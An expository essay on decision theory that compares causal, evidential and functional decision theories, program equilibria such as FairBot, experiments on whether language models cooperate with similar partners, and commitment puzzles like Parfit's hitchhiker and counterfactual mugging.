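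Timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky (2010) set out in *Timeless Decision Theory*, extends CDT's causal diagrams. An ordinary causal diagram misses the connection between two distant calculators working on the same sum, because no signal passes between them. Altair (2013) shows in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* that giving the calculators a common origin doesn't help. Once an observer knows how both calculators work, she learns nothing more from their history, so the diagram still treats their outputs as independent.

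Yudkowsky's solution is to add a *logical node* to the diagram, which stands for the answer and has arrows to both calculators. A TDT agent draws a similar node for the output of her own decision procedure, with arrows to her act and to the act of anyone else who runs that procedure. She sets the node's value and follows the arrows forward, as a CDT agent does with her act. If she sets it to "cooperate", she and the copy both cooperate and she gets 3. If she sets it to "defect", they both defect and she gets 1. Yudkowsky presents this as a formal version of superrationality.

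FDT is the successor to TDT. The two differ in how they use observations, but neither player here observes anything, so both theories lead to the same calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between two systems that compute the same function *subjunctive dependence*. When an FDT agent evaluates an option, she imagines changing whatever depends on her procedure's output in this way and holds everything else fixed, including things that merely correlate with it. For example, suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo are both pink and compute the same sum. A different correct answer would change both displays, but buying a green calculator in Paris would not change the color of the one in Tokyo.

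| Theory | What the agent varies | What she holds fixed | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Her act and its effects | The copy's move | 3*q* | 4*q* + 1 |
| EDT | Her act and everything correlated with it | Nothing | 3 | 1 |
| TDT and FDT | The output of the shared procedure, and so both moves | Whatever does not depend on that output | 3 | 1 |

A causal decision theorist will object that defecting still dominates. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that dominance depends on what one holds fixed. In their view, changing one copy's move while leaving the other's alone is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. On this view, the dominance argument restates CDT and doesn't independently support it. That seems right, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky and Soares have a better way of imagining the alternatives. To support their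 way, they argue that FDT agents do better against copies of themselves than CDT agents do.

FDT requires an agent to imagine its decision procedure giving a different output. But the output is a mathematical fact, so if the procedure outputs "cooperate", imagining any other output means imagining something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about such cases, and they call this FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. The problem matters little with an exact copy, because it is obvious what should change along with the output, but this is much less obvious when the copy is imperfect.

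### When the copy is not exact

Altair allows for a partner who may be running some other procedure. Let *s* be the probability that the partner runs the agent's own procedure, and let *c* be the probability that a partner running a different one cooperates. The expected payoffs for a TDT agent are then

cooperate: 3s + (1 − s) × 3c

defect: s + (1 − s) × (4c + 1)

Cooperating is better when 2*s* > (1 − *s*)(1 + *c*). This requires *s* to be above 1/3 if the other procedures always defect, and above 1/2 if they always cooperate. An agent who is sure that her partner runs an unrelated procedure (*s* = 0) defects, even if she is sure that the partner will cooperate.

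In this calculation the partner either runs the agent's procedure or doesn't. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, an essay from 2022, argues that with real agents, the partner almost never does. Real agents can't carry out a decision theory perfectly, so they rely on estimates and shortcuts, and two agents who developed separately will rely on different ones. Strictly speaking, their programs compute different functions, so each program needs its own logical node. Both nodes are downstream of the ideal theory that the programs approximate, but neither is downstream of the other. An FDT agent who sets her own node therefore doesn't change her partner's move, so she defects, as a CDT agent would.

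This argument applies to FDT with *logical counterfactuals*, where the agent sets the output of her procedure and works out what follows. The essay recommends conditional probabilities instead. The agent then estimates how likely her partner is to cooperate *given* that her own program outputs "cooperate". Two programs that approximate the same theory tend to agree, so her output is evidence about her partner's.

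Suppose each program returns the ideal theory's recommendation 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Neither agent has worked out which of the two options the ideal theory recommends, so each gives them even odds. The programs agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

| | Chance partner cooperates if agent cooperates | Chance partner cooperates if agent defects | Cooperating | Defecting |
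|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.82 | 0.18 | 2.46 | 1.72 |
| Logical counterfactuals | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 |

If the agent uses conditional probabilities, she cooperates, because 82% is above the 5/7 threshold. She would cooperate as long as each program followed the ideal theory at least about 83% of the time. If she uses logical counterfactuals, she would defect even if each program followed it 99.9% of the time.

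The cooperation in this example depends on the agent not knowing what the ideal theory recommends. If she finds out that it recommends cooperating, she expects her partner to cooperate 90% of the time whatever her own program does. Defecting is then worth 4.6 and cooperating 2.7, so she defects under both versions.

A defender of FDT might reply that the programs don't have to match everywhere, because two agents who use different shortcuts on hard problems might still handle a problem as simple as the Prisoner's Dilemma identically. The essay answers that the agents would have to agree exactly on which problems to treat as simple. This seems too strict, since two calculators can give the same answer to one sum even if one of them is bad at long division. But Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for FDT does support the essay's objection, because its node stands for the procedure's output *given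 this agent's model of the world*, and two agents rarely have identical models.

A reader's comment on the essay offers a better reply. Logical nodes are a practical tool for modelling what happens when an agent decides. Different agents may reasonably draw them differently, and an agent need not draw two nodes where one is enough. In the example, the agent could draw a single node for what this style of reasoning recommends and model each program as following it 90% of the time. Setting that node to "cooperate" gives an expected payoff of 2.89, compared with 1.29 for "defect", so an FDT agent with logical counterfactuals cooperates after all.

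The essay finds a version of this idea unstable, because an agent who treats herself as controlling the ideal theory really controls only her own program. If her partner is going to cooperate because of this useful fiction, she can defect and get 5. Her partner can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1.

I think the single node can be defended, but only with a rule for when two procedures are similar enough to share one. Nobody has supplied that rule, and Altair lists it as an open problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out what depends on what, in their sense, is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. An agent who shares nodes too freely will treat mere correlations as reasons to act, which is the mistake FDT was meant to avoid. So FDT as published doesn't settle what to do against a near copy.

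Conditional probabilities have problems too. In Troll Bridge, a logical counterpart of the smoking lesion, people usually think logical counterfactuals give the right answer and conditional probabilities the wrong one. Agents whose designers started from different principles may also be too weakly correlated to cooperate under either version. The essay therefore concludes only that anyone who already wants an agent to cooperate with similar partners has a reason to prefer conditional probabilities.

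This trouble does not arise when the partner studies the agent's own program, including its shortcuts. The partner's move then depends on that program's output, so even strict logical counterfactuals include this dependence.

### Programs that read each other

Suppose each player submits a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each program receives the other's source code before it moves. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* as a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one. His example was a program, now usually known as CliqueBot, that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 3 each. A player who submits anything else against CliqueBot gets at most 1, so the pair is an equilibrium.

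This cooperation breaks easily. Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that a stray comment in one program's code is enough to make both defect. It would be better for each program to respond to what the other does. A program could find this out by running the other, but if both try this, each runs the other running itself, and neither finishes.

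Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that the other program cooperates with it. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about what programs do. As long as these axioms don't prove anything false, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

DefectBot defects against everyone, so there is no proof that it cooperates, and FairBot defects too. Each gets 1. CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, and its code is so simple that FairBot quickly proves this and cooperates. Each gets 3, though FairBot could have got 5 by defecting.

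FairBot cooperates with another FairBot, though this is harder to see. Each cooperates only after proving that the other will, so it looks as if neither can go first and both must defect. Critch reports that he saw dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to work out the outcome without hints, and that all of them got it wrong at first, as he had.

### How Löb's theorem produces cooperation

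The proof uses Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that if Peano arithmetic proves "if X is provable, then X is true", it also proves X. This may be surprising, because one might expect Peano arithmetic to prove for every X that a proof of X guarantees its truth.

Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1.

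1. If A is provable, FairBot 2 finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
2. So if "A and B" is provable, both A and B are true.
3. Step 2 follows from the two programs' code, so Peano arithmetic can prove it.
4. Step 2 has the form "if X is provable, then X is true", with "A and B" as X. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

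Löb's own argument resolves the apparent circularity by using a statement L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then X is true", where X is again "A and B". Suppose that L is provable. Then the axioms prove both "if L is provable, then X is true" and "L is provable", so they prove X. By step 2, X is true. This reasoning proves that if L is provable, then X is true. That is equivalent to L, so the reasoning also proves L. Since L is provable, X is true.

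Two FairBots both cooperate, even though mutual defection may seem just as consistent, because FairBot has a rule to cooperate when it finds a proof that the other program cooperates and no matching rule for a proof of defection. By the same argument, two programs that defected only on finding a proof that the other defects would both defect.

The two FairBots don't need identical code. They can be written in different programming languages and, in many cases, use different axioms. Barasz and colleagues also describe PrudentBot, which fixes a weakness of FairBot by defecting against CooperateBot. PrudentBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and that the other program defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second condition. To check that condition, PrudentBot adds an axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs the axiom because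 FairBot defects against DefectBot only if Peano arithmetic contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove this about itself.

The table shows what each program earns.

| Program | Against DefectBot | Against CooperateBot | Against an exact copy | Against a rewritten copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

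Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot, which may seem unkind, by pointing out that many things in the world are CooperateBots in a sense. A cold virus, for example, "cooperates" with its host by not mutating in a way that would make her much sicker. Nobody thinks the host therefore owes the virus a favour and should infect her friends.

### How far the result reaches

The original FairBot may search for a proof forever. Critch showed that the result still holds if FairBot gives up on proofs longer than some limit *k*, provided *k* is large enough. He also showed that two differently written programs will cooperate if each is "fair", which roughly means that it cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that the other will. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since checked the theory of such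 limited programs by computer, and they find that cooperation increases as programs learn more about each other. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, says that how large *k* must be is still an open question. If it must be astronomically large, real programs won't be able to cooperate this way.

Levine also describes an alternative that avoids proofs. A program can simulate its partner and copy the result, but with some small probability, say 5%, cooperate without simulating anything. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after 20 programs on average. The last program cooperates, and every other program in the chain copies that result. The program is slightly vulnerable to DefectBot, because it still cooperates 5% of the time and so averages 0.95 where FairBot gets 1.

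No program is best against every partner, because someone can always write a partner that cooperates with everyone except that program. Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot dilemma. Their players may need enormous computations, and they exchange source code with perfect reliability, which is only very loosely comparable to people's ability to read one another.

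FairBot is a fixed rule rather than a decision theory because it never compares payoffs. Altair points out that TDT, by contrast, would defect against a partner who always cooperates. But an agent can use a decision theory to choose whether to submit FairBot. Even a CDT agent has a reason to submit it if she expects to face another FairBot, because her partner will read the program she picks, so her choice causally affects her partner's move. If she instead decides after her partner has already read how she decides, CDT favours defecting, and a partner who understands this will have defected too. Critch observes that a program like FairBot benefits from its cooperative output before producing it.

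The table below uses the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The program reader cooperates only if it establishes that the agent will cooperate, and the agent decides without knowing the reader's move. For FairBot, a near copy is a FairBot with rewritten code, and an independent stranger is a player whose program FairBot cannot read.

| | Exact copy | Near copy | Program reader | Independent stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
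| CDT | Defects | Defects | Defects, unless it can choose its program before the reading | Defects |
| EDT | Cooperates | Cooperates if the chance of a match is above 5/7 | Cooperates if the reader is reliable enough | Defects |
| TDT, and FDT with logical counterfactuals | Cooperates | Defects, unless it gives both procedures one node | Cooperates if the reader is reliable enough | Defects |
| FDT with conditional probabilities | Cooperates | Cooperates if the chance of a match is above 5/7 | Cooperates if the reader is reliable enough | Defects |
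| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |

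## Do people and AI models cooperate more with partners who resemble them?

People and AI models both seem to cooperate more with partners who resemble them, at least under some conditions. This might be because a player takes her own choice as evidence about what a similar partner will do, as an EDT agent does. She might instead just be kinder to partners who are like her, regardless of whether their choices are correlated with hers.

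### People who treat their own choice as evidence

Psychologists call the first habit evidential reasoning. Melissa Acevedo and Joachim Krueger studied it in several papers, including *Evidential Reasoning in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Acevedo and Krueger, 2005). Krueger (2008) summarised their central idea: people project their own preferences and intentions onto others, and do so more when the social distance is small. Most people firmly expect members of their own groups to act as they do, but have little expectation either way about whether outsiders will.

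Projection could lead someone to favour her own group even if she cares no more about its members than about outsiders. Suppose she thinks a member of her group has a 75% chance of choosing as she does, and an outsider a 50% chance. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold for cooperating is about 71%, so she cooperates with members of her group and defects against outsiders.

In *Perceptions of Self and Other in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Krueger and Acevedo, 2007), players who projected their own attitudes onto others were more likely to cooperate. The effect was independent of concern for reputation and self-image, which could also motivate cooperation because people regard cooperators as more moral than defectors. But this is a difference between people, so it doesn't show that projection causes cooperation. For example, being trusting might lead someone both to assume that others are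 like her and to cooperate.

Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, who staged the Newcomb problem with a fictitious computer program, also varied what players of a Prisoner's Dilemma knew about their partner's move. Players cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the partner had defected, 16% when they knew the partner had cooperated, and 37% when they did not know the partner's move. Someone who follows the dominance argument has no reason to behave differently when the move is unknown. The difference makes sense for someone who reasons evidentially, because her choice stops being evidence about the partner's move once she knows it. Shafir and Tversky thought people were acting as if they could influence the partner, without really believing that they could.

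People also respond to similarities that give almost no evidence of how a partner will choose in a dilemma. Kundu and colleagues mention a 2004 experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday. This looks like kindness or habit. In most real encounters, such motives are mixed with the expectation that a similar partner will choose similarly, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

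### Nine language models and a similarity score

Researchers can control what a language model knows about its partner more tightly than what a person knows. They can also instruct the model to care only about its own points, although it may not comply. Early models were fairly generous by default. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024) describes an experiment in which a model cooperated 65.4% of the time in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 37% in a meta-analysis of human experiments. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas, whether or not they reason at length before answering.

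Kundu and colleagues asked whether information about similarity would change this. They gave nine models a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and told each to maximise its own points. They also told each model that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, where X measured how similarly the two reasoned and reached conclusions in the same strategic problem. Both agents knew the similarity score. Each model replied with a probability for each move. They varied X from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and took ten samples at each value.

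Every model except GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, defected essentially every time when similarity wasn't mentioned. The models behaved very differently from one another when they were given a similarity score.

| Model | Response as the score rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Sharp switch from defecting to cooperating |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Gradual switch from defecting to cooperating |
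| Qwen 3.5 27B | Cooperation rises from none to full |
| GPT-4o | Mixes the two moves at every score, and cooperates a little more at high ones |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates 70% of the time at a score of 80%, and falls back to none at higher scores |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects at every score |

The six models in the first three rows all reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. With only ten samples, a middling figure such as Claude's 70% could easily be off by 15 points, but the sharp switches and flat refusals are too clear-cut for sampling error to matter. A more serious limitation is that the researchers mostly chose inexpensive models and set them to reason briefly, so the results may not carry over to the strongest systems.

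Two variations suggest that most of the models that switch are doing something like an expected-value calculation. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10, which leaves the trade-off unchanged, had little effect on the models' behavior. Raising the benefit of a partner's cooperation instead led Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma to cooperate almost fully at scores of only 10% to 30%. Gemini also switched more sharply when it reasoned for longer.

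The models' responses to other variations are harder to explain as calculation. When the researchers described a partner as "30% different" instead of "70% similar", and reworded the other scores in the same way, Gemma cooperated only with a partner who was 0% different, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated to some extent even when the researchers told them only that a score existed but was not available.

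### Four other games

The same scores had different effects in other games. In the public goods game, each of three players either keeps one unit or contributes it to a pool, which grows by half before all three share it equally. A contributor gets back only 0.5 units from their own contribution, so not contributing is dominant.

In the three-player game, only Gemini cooperated at high rates, at scores of 60% and above. DeepSeek and Gemma never exceeded 42%, and Claude did not cooperate at all. Kundu and colleagues suggest that a second partner makes a score less reassuring, because two partners who each have a 50% chance of following the player will both do so only 25% of the time. But a contributor also gains when just one of them follows. If each follows with probability *b*, her contribution costs her 0.5 and brings in 0.5 × 2*b* on average, so she gains by contributing when *b* is above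 1/2. The two-player game has the same threshold, so models that cooperate in that game but not in this one are applying their reasoning inconsistently.

In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each set a price from 2 to 5, and each can gain by slightly undercutting the other. Gemini mostly behaved as it had in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while Gemma cooperated only at a score of 100%, and then about 60% of the time. In Stag Hunt, hunting the stag together pays best, but choosing to hunt it is risky because the partner may not join. Models already cooperated often without a score, and scores changed their behaviour mainly when they were low, which made the models cooperate less.

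The game of Chicken reverses the usual effect of dissimilarity. Two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to give way. Most models gave way about 90% of the time when they were given no similarity score, and more often when they were given one. At 0% similarity, however, Gemma always drove straight on. Its reasoning was that a completely different driver would not make the same move, so going straight was safe. This takes the correlation into account, but it assumes that 0% similarity means the drivers will make opposite moves, when it could just as well mean that their moves are unrelated.

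### What the models wrote about their reasons

Kundu and colleagues used another language model to search the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was an important consideration for every model in every scenario, and concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. Superrational reasoning, which starts from the symmetry between the players, became steadily more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. So the models that cooperated mostly justified cooperation as a way to maximise their own payoff. Written reasoning doesn't always produce the answer it accompanies, but the models' response to changed payoffs also suggests that they cooperated for selfish reasons.

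Many models treated the score as the chance that the partner would make the same move. Most of these assumed that the partner would otherwise defect, so at a score of 60%, cooperating is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and defecting is worth 1. A few assumed that the partner would otherwise do the opposite of whatever they did. Claude assumed this in one answer at a score of 80%, and compared 1.6 for cooperating with 1.4 for defecting.

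The two assumptions give thresholds of 50% and 75%. Because the scores went up in steps of ten, the first scores above these thresholds were 60% and 80%. These are the ends of the range in which six models reached full cooperation.

GPT 5.4 mini used the dominance argument even at 100% similarity, writing that both players reason the same way, so both will defect. Claude gave the same argument at 100%, which may help explain why its cooperation collapsed where the case for cooperating was strongest. Being told that a partner reasons identically doesn't settle what the shared reasoning will conclude. A model that has already accepted the dominance argument takes "identical" to mean that its partner has accepted it too, while a model that hasn't yet reached a conclusion can compare the possible shared conclusions to see which would be better.

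### When the score means nothing

An EDT agent should care about a similarity score only if it is evidence about how the partner will choose. To test whether models behave this way, Kundu and colleagues told five of them where the score supposedly came from. The sources included moral dilemmas, a personality test, expert-level exam questions and a career questionnaire. For two other sources, the score compared coin tosses or dice rolls that an outside process had assigned to each agent, so a high score meant only that two random sequences happened to match.

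The source of the score made little difference. Gemini and Claude treated matching coin tosses much like matching moral judgements, even though the prompt told them how often random sequences agree and asked them to think hard about how relevant the test was. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated the random sources as noise, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. So some of the apparent evidential reasoning is a response to the word "similar", much as people respond to a shared birthday.

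The researchers also computed real similarity scores by giving five models the same tests and comparing their answers, then had the models play each other with those scores. In this game, each player gets 1 for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation. The models averaged 1.73 with scores from the moral dilemmas and 1.71 with scores from the personality test. Their answers on the expert exam differed so much that, with those scores, they almost always defected and averaged 1.02.

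In another version, each model estimated for itself how similar a partner was by reading the partner's answers and explanations, without seeing its own answers. The average for the expert exam rose to 1.62. The models rated their partners as highly similar after reading their reasoning, although the partners were no more alike than before.

This makes exploitation possible. GPT 5.4 mini scores as fairly similar to the other models on most of the tests, but it defects whatever the score. A partner that relies on the score will cooperate with it and get nothing. An agent deciding whether to cooperate needs to know how often its partner makes the same choice in this kind of game, and agreement about moral dilemmas is weak evidence of that.

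### An equilibrium for players who resemble each other

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player would gain by changing alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual defection qualifies. Kundu and colleagues define a *similarity equilibrium*, which allows for the possibility that the other player makes the same change. Both players start with the same choice. If one changes, the other makes the same change with probability *b* and otherwise keeps the original choice. The starting point is a similarity equilibrium if neither player expects to gain from any change. When *b* is 0, this is the same as a Nash equilibrium. When *b* is 1, the players are exact copies and must make whichever choice is best for both to make.

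Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and *b* is the probability that a player's partner follows if she switches. If both players are cooperating, each gets 3. A player who switches to defecting gets 1 if her partner follows and 5 otherwise, or 5 − 4*b* on average, so switching doesn't help her if *b* is at least 1/2. If both are defecting, each gets 1. A player who switches to cooperating gets 3 if her partner follows and 0 otherwise, or 3*b* on average, so switching doesn't help her if *b* is at most 1/3.

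These figures are lower than the 5/7 that an EDT agent needed earlier, because that calculation assumed something different about a partner who doesn't match.

| Partner who does not match | Cooperating | Defecting | Cooperating is better when *b* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the opposite | 3*b* | 5 − 4*b* | 5/7 |
| Carries on cooperating | 3 | 5 − 4*b* | 1/2 |
| Carries on defecting | 3*b* | 1 | 1/3 |

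A cooperator risks getting 0 if a mismatched partner always does the opposite of what she does. She doesn't take that risk if both players are already cooperating, because her partner keeps cooperating unless she switches and it follows. So an agent needs to know what its partner would do by default, as well as the chance of a match.

The definition also covers players who choose at random, which makes cooperation harder to sustain. If both players are cooperating, one might switch to defecting 1% of the time. She gains 2 whenever she defects alone. If her partner adopts the same policy, it will also defect 1% of the time, but nearly always on different occasions, and she loses 3 on each of those. The switch benefits her unless 3*b* is at least 2, so mutual cooperation is fully stable only when *b* is 2/3 or more.

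By the same reasoning, a player in mutual defection who occasionally cooperates loses 1 each time she does so and gains 4 whenever a partner who has followed her cooperates. Mutual defection is therefore stable only when *b* is 1/4 or less. When *b* is between 1/4 and 2/3, both players cooperate with probability (4*b* − 1)/(1 + *b*). At *b* = 1/2, for example, they cooperate two thirds of the time.

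The experiment's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 avoid this complication. The only equilibrium is cooperation when *b* is above 1/2 and defection when it is below. With high reasoning effort, Gemini switched at exactly this point. Some other games have no similarity equilibrium for certain values of *b*. For example, the Traveler's Dilemma with four prices has none when *b* is between 2/5 and 1/2.

### Similarity that depends on the policies themselves

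In that experiment the score was fixed before the models played, so a CDT agent would ignore it. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study a case where even a CDT agent can have a reason to cooperate. Two people each submit a program to play a Prisoner's Dilemma for them. Each program sees only a number measuring how different the two programs are, whereas FairBot sees its opponent's code.

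Suppose each program has a threshold and cooperates if the number it sees is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1. The payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0. If both thresholds are 1, the gap is 0, so the number never exceeds 1. Both programs therefore always cooperate, and each player gets 3.

One player now tries to cheat by lowering her threshold to 0.9, which makes the gap 0.1. Her program cooperates if the random amount is at most 0.8, so it defects 20% of the time, and at these payoffs each defection earns her 1 more than cooperating would. But her partner's program also receives a larger difference and defects 10% of the time, and she loses 3 each time it does. She gains 0.2, loses 0.3 and ends up with 2.9. Neither player can do better by changing the threshold, so mutual cooperation is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.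 The players need no evidential reasoning, because a player's choice of program *causes* her partner's program to receive a different number.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, this one number supports all the cooperative outcomes that full access to each other's code would support. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, though. Two programs that started with random settings generally ended up defecting when each was trained to do as well as possible against the other. When the researchers first trained the programs to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents, further training against each other led to partial cooperation.

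### Shared reasoning or shared identity?

A model that cooperates with a copy of itself might be responding to the correlation between their choices or might just favour its own kind. Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026) separated these explanations in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a study of seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy, so their apparent loyalty to their own kind was a response to expected agreement.

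This fits the evidential account better than the coin-toss result does. The difference may arise because Za and colleagues told models whether the partner would reach the same conclusion, whereas a model that sees a score from a coin-tossing test has to notice for itself that the score predicts nothing. The models also differed a great deal, and some responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be "rational", which is perhaps unsurprising because decision theorists disagree about what the instruction means here.

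Agents outside the laboratory will seldom receive a similarity score, but they may be able to infer similarity from how a partner has behaved. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents a record of their earlier interactions with each other, or of how each had played against the same third parties. The agents that planned ahead settled consistently into stable cooperation.

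Their explanation starts from an agent that is uncertain about its own decision procedure and predicts its own actions along with everyone else's. If the records suggest that its partner behaves similarly, then an agent that finds itself inclined to cooperate will expect its partner to cooperate too. If the agents have dealt with each other before, ordinary reciprocity could also encourage cooperation. The version with third parties is the cleaner test because the two agents have no past dealings to reward or punish.

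### Do more capable models favour evidential decision theory?

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions in 2024 that tests how models handle Newcomb-like problems. Some questions have correct answers. For example, one asks whether someone about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes should wear a sleep mask. Others ask for an attitude, such as whether to cooperate with an exact copy that moves later without seeing the first move. Models that did better on the first kind tended to favour EDT more often on the second. Kundu and colleagues note that Anthropic found the same pattern when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, and Anthropic has since repeated the finding for Claude Fable 5.

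"Favourable to EDT" here mostly means "unfavourable to CDT". Emery Cooper, who co-wrote the test, looked at 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully side with EDT. Cooper judged that EDT and FDT give the same answer on 13 of them and that only two clearly depend on how the theories treat observations. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a model leans towards EDT or FDT.

Some departures from the EDT answer also have little to do with preferring CDT. In one question, an AI assistant notices that a program will produce an agent that behaves more as CDT recommends, and the model must say whether the assistant has to warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as a CDT answer, though there are many other reasons to answer "no". Cooper sets 16 such questions apart. In another case, a version of the smoking lesion, the model chose the equivalent of not smoking,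 although FDT recommends smoking, as does EDT when the tickle defence applies.

The drift towards EDT is compatible with a trend that Tewolde and colleagues describe, in which models with stronger reasoning cooperate less in dilemmas. EDT recommends cooperating only with a partner whose choice is correlated with one's own. A model with no information about its partner may have no evidence of such a correlation and defect, then cooperate when it learns that the partner reasons as it does. Most of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested did this.

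The growing preference for EDT among capable models is weak evidence that EDT is right, because the models did not reach that answer independently. They learned from human writing, including a large online literature by critics of CDT. Their answers also depend on which opinions they give weight to. In one informal test, Claude Fable took both boxes in Newcomb's problem by default, but took one box when the user told it to set aside the views of most philosophers.

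Better results in the games would not settle the matter either. Two copies of DeepSeek that are told they are identical get 2 points each, and two copies of GPT 5.4 mini get 1. A causal decision theorist accepts these figures but replies that each copy of DeepSeek would have got 3 by defecting while the other cooperated. Kundu and colleagues offer their equilibrium as a description of how models behave, and they likewise note that someone who regards similarity as mere correlation will defect whatever the similarity score. Experiments can measure how often partners who seem alike really do choose alike, which matters to an EDT agent but not to a CDT agent.

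## Should an agent keep to a plan after an observation has made it costly?

If the player in Newcomb's problem can see into both boxes, EDT recommends taking both, as CDT does, because her choice is no longer evidence about their contents. Most players who reason this way leave with $1,000. They lose money because they update on what they see, and the same kind of loss occurs in problems that look quite different.

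### Three plans that turn costly

In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller is stranded in the desert, and a driver will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him when they arrive. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) sets the value to her of the risk of dying in the desert at −$1,000,000. Suppose the fare is $1,000 and the driver predicts correctly 99% of the time.

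Once in town, the traveller has observed that she is safe. A CDT agent reasons that paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. An EDT agent is certain of the rescue whether or not she pays, so paying is not good news. Both keep the money, and the driver, who can usually foresee this, usually leaves them in the desert. On average, the two kinds of traveller can expect:

would pay: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −$10,990

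would not pay: 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × (−1,000,000) = −$990,000

Before the driver decides, a CDT or EDT agent would therefore give up as much as $979,010 for a way to bind herself to paying him.

In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the player sees whether the million is there before she chooses. MacDermott and colleagues have the predictor put it there if and only if it expects her to take one box *on seeing the million*. A CDT or EDT agent who sees it is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, so she takes both boxes. But she will rarely see it, because the predictor expected this. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, her four possible policies have these average results:

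| If the million is there | If it is not | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | $10,010 |

CDT and EDT agents follow the policy in the third row, which is worth $979,010 less than the best policy. The gap is the same as in the hitchhiker's case, because adding $1,001,000 to each of the hitchhiker's outcomes gives the payoffs here.

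The predictor's rule is worded carefully because of the policy in the last row. If the predictor had to foresee only whether she would take one box, a player with this policy would prove it wrong whatever it predicted. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, excludes such players from the game. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by having the predictor foresee her response to one particular observation.

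An EDT agent would bind herself to taking one box at any time before she looks. A CDT agent would do so only before the predictor acts, since binding herself later can't change what is in the box. Meacham points out that being able to bind herself doesn't help a CDT agent if the predictor acted before she was born.

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which keeping to the plan seems to bring the agent nothing. A trustworthy predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays her a prize, but only if it predicts that she would have handed over the $100 after tails. Omega tells her all this after the coin has landed tails, and it will never deal with her again.

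She has observed that she lost the toss. Paying can't cause her to win the prize, and it isn't evidence that she will, so CDT and EDT agents both refuse. Before the toss, the sums look different. With a prize of $1,000 and a perfect predictor, they are:

would pay: ½ × (−100) + ½ × 1,000 = $450

would refuse: ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = $0

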